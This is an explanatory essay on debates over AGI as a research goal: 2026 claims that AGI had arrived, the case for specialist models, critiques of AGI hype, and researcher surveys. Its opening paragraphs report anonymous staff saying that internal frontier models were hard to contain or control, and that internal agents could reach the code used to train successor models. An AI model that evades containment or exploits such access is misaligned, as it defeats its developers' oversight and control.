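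In November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than the public ones. They said these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An unreleased Anthropic model had already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

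The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what should happen next. Some think the control problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

This testimony is important because few outsiders can examine the models. But the sources are anonymous, worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and the article gives no test results that others could check. Their accounts mainly support the premises about training and detection, and are much weaker evidence that any model seeks lasting power over people.

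Neither company denied in its published response that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic also wrote, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping it internal prevents misuse by the public, but a company's own agents may have more access than a customer's, including to the code and computers the company uses to train its next model.

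## Whether AGI is a good research goal

Some critics oppose building AGI because they think it would be dangerous. Others reject it as a research goal for reasons that would apply even if it were perfectly safe. They argue that the term is too vague to guide research, that specialised systems work better, or that pursuing AGI encourages bad science and excludes too many people.

### The case for the goal

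Supporters argue that solving problems one at a time doesn't produce a mind, which is why Wang and Goertzel complained in 2012 that AI had many good parts and no way to put them together. A chess program and a stroke-diagnosis program running side by side will not detect that an opponent has begun to play strangely because he is having a stroke. If intelligence consists largely of making such connections, researchers who never aim at it are unlikely to reach it.

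A distant goal that many people share can also help them decide what to work on and what to drop. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman explains a month of deals and announcements by saying that OpenAI is trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that OpenAI has abandoned video generation because it believes its language models are the right design to bet on. Brockman considers the debate about how far text models can go settled: "it is going to go to AGI." If he is wrong, the shared goal will have concentrated a great deal of effort on the wrong approach.

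The third argument is that general systems have already outperformed some specialised ones. Engineers once built separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions, and one language model now does all three, usually better. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a wider pattern, which he called the bitter lesson, in which methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge of a subject.

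Researchers were divided about the goal even before ChatGPT. In a survey of people who study language processing, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field. Those who agreed were more likely to think recent research had made significant progress towards AGI (74%, compared with 37% of the rest).

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according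 to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. It also notes that none of this makes the claim false. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported a similar claim by Huang in March, which he based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026).

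Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to conclude that Astra is not AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, made a testable prediction, saying he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Two months later, Humanity's First Exam found that even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was inconsistent on some very easy questions.

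On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The proposals include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain by its design. For both, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Another proposal turns universal intelligence into a practical test by automatically generating new environments and adjusting to the agent's speed and level.

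Astra did very well on some tests, scoring 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Nobody had tested it on several other abilities in the comparison. Abdullahi (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. The omission is surprising because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

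### Does a goal need an agreed definition?

A science can progress before scientists agree on what they are studying. Instrument makers built thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature is, and biologists still disagree about what counts as a species. Several definitions of AGI are also much more precise than Huang's silence would suggest, including those of Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues.

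The comparison with thermometers supports AGI as a research goal less than it first appears to. Early thermometers gave different numbers, but they all showed boiling water as hotter than ice. Precise definitions of AGI can disagree about whether a system matches people at all. On ARC-AGI-3, which follows Chollet's idea of intelligence, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, it would probably lose most of the marks for long-term memory, so it would not be AGI.

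A researcher can still choose one definition and work towards it. *Pathways to AGI* describes an unusually concrete standard from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This settles some questions that OpenAI's charter leaves open, such as what "most" work means. Mann decided that he could do without the term "AGI" and calls the result "transformative AI".

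In the same report, *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) call companies' definitions of AGI political instruments, because each draws attention to what the company does well and postpones questions about the rest. They would treat AGI as a contested area of research instead of a milestone for the winning company to declare. That seems right. The term's vagueness does little harm to a researcher who states a definition and tests against it, but it makes an announcement like Huang's impossible to check.

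### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should specialise. Besides their arguments about finite energy and the limits of human ability, they say that a whole field's goal must be achievable, fit its name, and allow people to measure progress towards it. They reject universal intelligence as unachievable, and OpenAI's definition as unmeasurable because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. They also reject definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities as inconsistent, because they don't consider those abilities general.

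Changing the name could answer that last complaint. They reply that the name affects what people build. Researchers who think human intelligence is general may try to copy it, and so overlook useful work that no person can do.

Their positive case for specialization starts with biology. A species that can live in many environments has traits suited to each of them, but never the ideal combination for any one. They see the same trade-off in neural networks, where training on two tasks can cause "negative transfer", a drop in performance that occurs when the tasks compete for the same weights or push them in opposite directions. AlphaFold, by contrast, succeeded because it was designed and trained for a single scientific problem. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

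They accept Sutton's bitter lesson but think people draw the wrong conclusion from it. They argue that as computers get faster, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it specializes in proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They suggest measuring how quickly it learns new skills. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of its data without human labels, and from world models, which predict how a situation will change. They also want more variety in research, because they think the field has settled too early on models that generate one token at a time.

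One of their objections to such models is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current reasoning models often write that many tokens and check their work as they go, and Astra could hardly have scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics if every mistake ruined the answer.

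A bigger problem with SAI as an alternative to AGI is that it requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI do. A system that can learn to beat people at anything they do would be an AGI by Voss's definition. The specialists would be its products, just as a chess network is the product of AlphaZero's training method. SAI also has trouble meeting the third of its proponents' own conditions, because they limit it to tasks with "utility" but leave others to decide what has utility. Testers would have to decide which tasks count before they could measure anything.

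### Societies of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) proposes many small expert models in place of one large general one. Each would learn from an explicit map of its subject, such as a knowledge graph, which records facts as links between things (this drug blocks that enzyme). A program would follow chains of links to generate training problems whose answers are known to be correct. Another small model, the orchestrator, would divide each request among the experts. For example, to evaluate a new drug, it would send legal questions to one expert model and biochemistry questions to another, and these models would reconcile their findings.

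Belova and colleagues expect that an answer would use far less energy because only the relevant experts would run, that some experts could run on a phone, and that an organisation could replace an outdated expert without retraining the others. They also think general language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out rigorous concepts. In their view, other subjects need similar structure before a model can learn to reason about them.

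The orchestrator is the weak point, because dividing a problem correctly often requires understanding it. For example, a drug's legal status might depend on whether the body converts it into a banned substance. An orchestrator that didn't know the chemistry could matter might send the legal question to an expert who knew nothing about it. Shared concepts would help the experts communicate, but someone would have to anticipate which concepts they needed.

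### What general models did in 2026

Mathematics used to be a good example of the advantages of specialisation. Belova and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which solved Olympiad problems by combining a language model with a program that made deductions only in geometry. General models have since gone much further. Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath and put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. In programming, METR found that the best general models could finish tasks that take a person about a week. The programming agent Claude Code runs on the same family of models as the agent that ran Anthropic's vending machine, so learning one job evidently didn't prevent the models from learning the other.

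These results are strong evidence against the claim that breadth must reduce depth. They are weaker evidence against the view of Belova and colleagues, who had already made an exception for mathematics and programming. Computers can check much of the work in both fields, so developers can give a model a lot of practice, and a "general" model is probably somewhat specialized in them. General models did much worse on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

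Goldfeder and colleagues also reply that some of the best general models route each query to specialised parts of the network, which they count as a victory for specialisation. But routing is equally a way for one system to be broad and keep the benefits of specialisation, so the two sides disagree here mainly about where to draw the boundary of a system. A general agent can also run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a chemist does.

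Cost may determine the choice between a general model and a specialist more often than ability does, as Nilsson's argument for a single educable system implies. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per query, while a specialist costs $500,000 to build and 1 cent per query. The specialist becomes cheaper after about 5.6 million queries. A company that screens millions of scans should build one, but a law firm with a few hundred unusual contracts should not. These prices are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ones and suggests that both kinds of system will remain useful.

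### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals of any kind. The paper describes six "traps" that affect much of AI research and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | Journalists repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
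| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers say a model has "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A judgement about what matters passes for a technical fact | Universal intelligence leaves out which abilities a society should want |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money selects the goal | OpenAI measures AGI by economic value |
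| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Most papers that depend on "generality" never define it |
| Normalised exclusion | Few people have a say in the goals | Universities can't afford the computing that large companies use |

Part of the trap of bad science is confusing exploring with testing. A researcher might try twenty changes to a model, find that one raises its score, and write the paper as if she had predicted the improvement. Readers can catch this more easily when a paper makes a specific claim. If the claim is that the model is a step towards AGI, almost any higher score seems to support it.

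"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that create more work for engineers later. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions where people will use it. If a company says its product works in any environment, nobody knows which conditions to test.

The history of neural networks also illustrates the goal lottery. For decades most researchers neglected them, while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that a field with too little variety can overlook a good idea for a long time.

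They make three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals. The field should pursue many goals using many approaches, with computing power spread more evenly among them. More people should help set those goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, people the results will affect, and the workers who label training data.

They also consider the reply that better definitions of AGI would avoid the traps. They credit *Levels of AGI* with avoiding the illusion of consensus and admit they can't rule out other successes. They still reject the goal because AGI appeals to people mostly as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word will attract hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

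That suggestion is at least as vague as AGI. Someone who wants to automate every job and someone who wants to prevent that can both say they are benefiting human beings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways to test whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic discussion can deal with the disagreements. This answer works better for a particular product, such as a hearing aid, than for a whole field.

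Their case that AGI makes the traps worse is also incomplete. They rely on examples and earlier criticism, and don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Money and fashion would still influence AI if nobody had coined the term AGI.

The recommendation to pursue many approaches is stronger. Many AGI researchers would welcome it, because they saw the field overlook general-purpose projects when AGI was unfashionable and now see it overlook alternatives to language models when AGI is fashionable.

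### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such a poorly defined goal could attract so much money. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which makes the promise nearly impossible to check in the present, whereas ordinary hype promises results soon and so can soon disappoint. A company that promises artificial insulin has clearly failed if it produces none, but one that promises AGI can change the date, the definition or the expected benefits.

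Belsunces Gonçalves separates uncertainties about AGI itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it is worth) from uncertainties about its effects on government, the economy, international relations, ethics and human survival. Technology leaders respond to these uncertainties with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists have reason to spread these stories, since the promise of a vast future market can justify investing in a company that makes no profit. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these fictions weaken democratic control by making regulation seem obsolete and private companies seem the natural guardians of humanity's future.

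The AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly objects that companies present AGI as the next step for language models but offer little beyond speculation to support this. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the companies' predictions as marketing.

The study of deep hype draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it is good evidence of how they talk. It can't show how much of the investment depends on that talk, since investors may also want a share of products that already sell. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found that the market didn't react to Huang's announcement, which is some evidence against the idea that investors respond to the word itself. Perhaps they had already taken the promise into account, or didn't believe him.

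A company's claim can also be true even if the company has a motive to exaggerate. Companies promised systems that could reason about unfamiliar problems, and by 2026 they had models that did so on several difficult tests. The idea of deep hype best fits distant, vague promises, such as Altman's statements about superintelligence, and doesn't fit a company's prediction of a particular score by a particular date.

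### What AI researchers prefer

For a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its members and others about AGI as a research goal. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, which covers 17 topics, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey had 475 respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% were academics and 53% were in North America.

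| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Which should come first? | 77% an acceptable balance of risk and benefit; 23% the direct pursuit of AGI |
| Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Should AGI research stop until full safety mechanisms exist? | 70% opposed |
| Should AGI be publicly owned if private companies develop it? | 82% in favour |

van der Weij passes on the report's own conclusion from the first result, that there is no consensus on AGI as the field's main goal. That is fair, but it would be wrong to conclude that 77% oppose AGI. The two options aren't opposites, because someone can want to build AGI and still put safety first. The 70% who opposed a halt suggest that many respondents do.

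These percentages may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% chose the one on AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose AGI, about 150 people answered those questions. The survey also predates Astra, so the doubts about scaling may have weakened since.

Francesca Rossi, who led the panel and works at IBM, has a different reservation. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that she told IBM that people mean different things by AGI, and that if it implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead. Most definitions of AGI require the ability to do people's work but don't cover whether anyone should use it to replace them.

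### The word, the goal and the pursuit

Some critics of AGI object to the term, others to the goal, and others to the way companies pursue it. These objections have different remedies.

| Objection | Target | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can tell whether AGI has arrived | The word | Attach a definition and a test to every claim |
| Human abilities aren't really general | The word | Choose another name |
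| One system can't do everything well | The goal | Build specialists |
| A field shouldn't have a single overriding aim | The goal | Pursue several specific aims |
| AGI would be too dangerous | The goal | Don't build it |
| Large language models get too much of the money | The pursuit | Fund other designs |
| A few companies make the decisions | The pursuit | Give more people a say |
| Promises are too distant to check | The pursuit | Make nearer, measurable predictions |

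Goldfeder and colleagues reject the term "AGI" and much of the current pursuit, but the goal they propose is close to AGI. Belova and colleagues mainly oppose building one enormous model; they expect their society of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go furthest, because they would object to any single aim for the whole field, however clearly defined. Altman objects only to the term, so he can call it irrelevant while his company keeps pursuing the goal.
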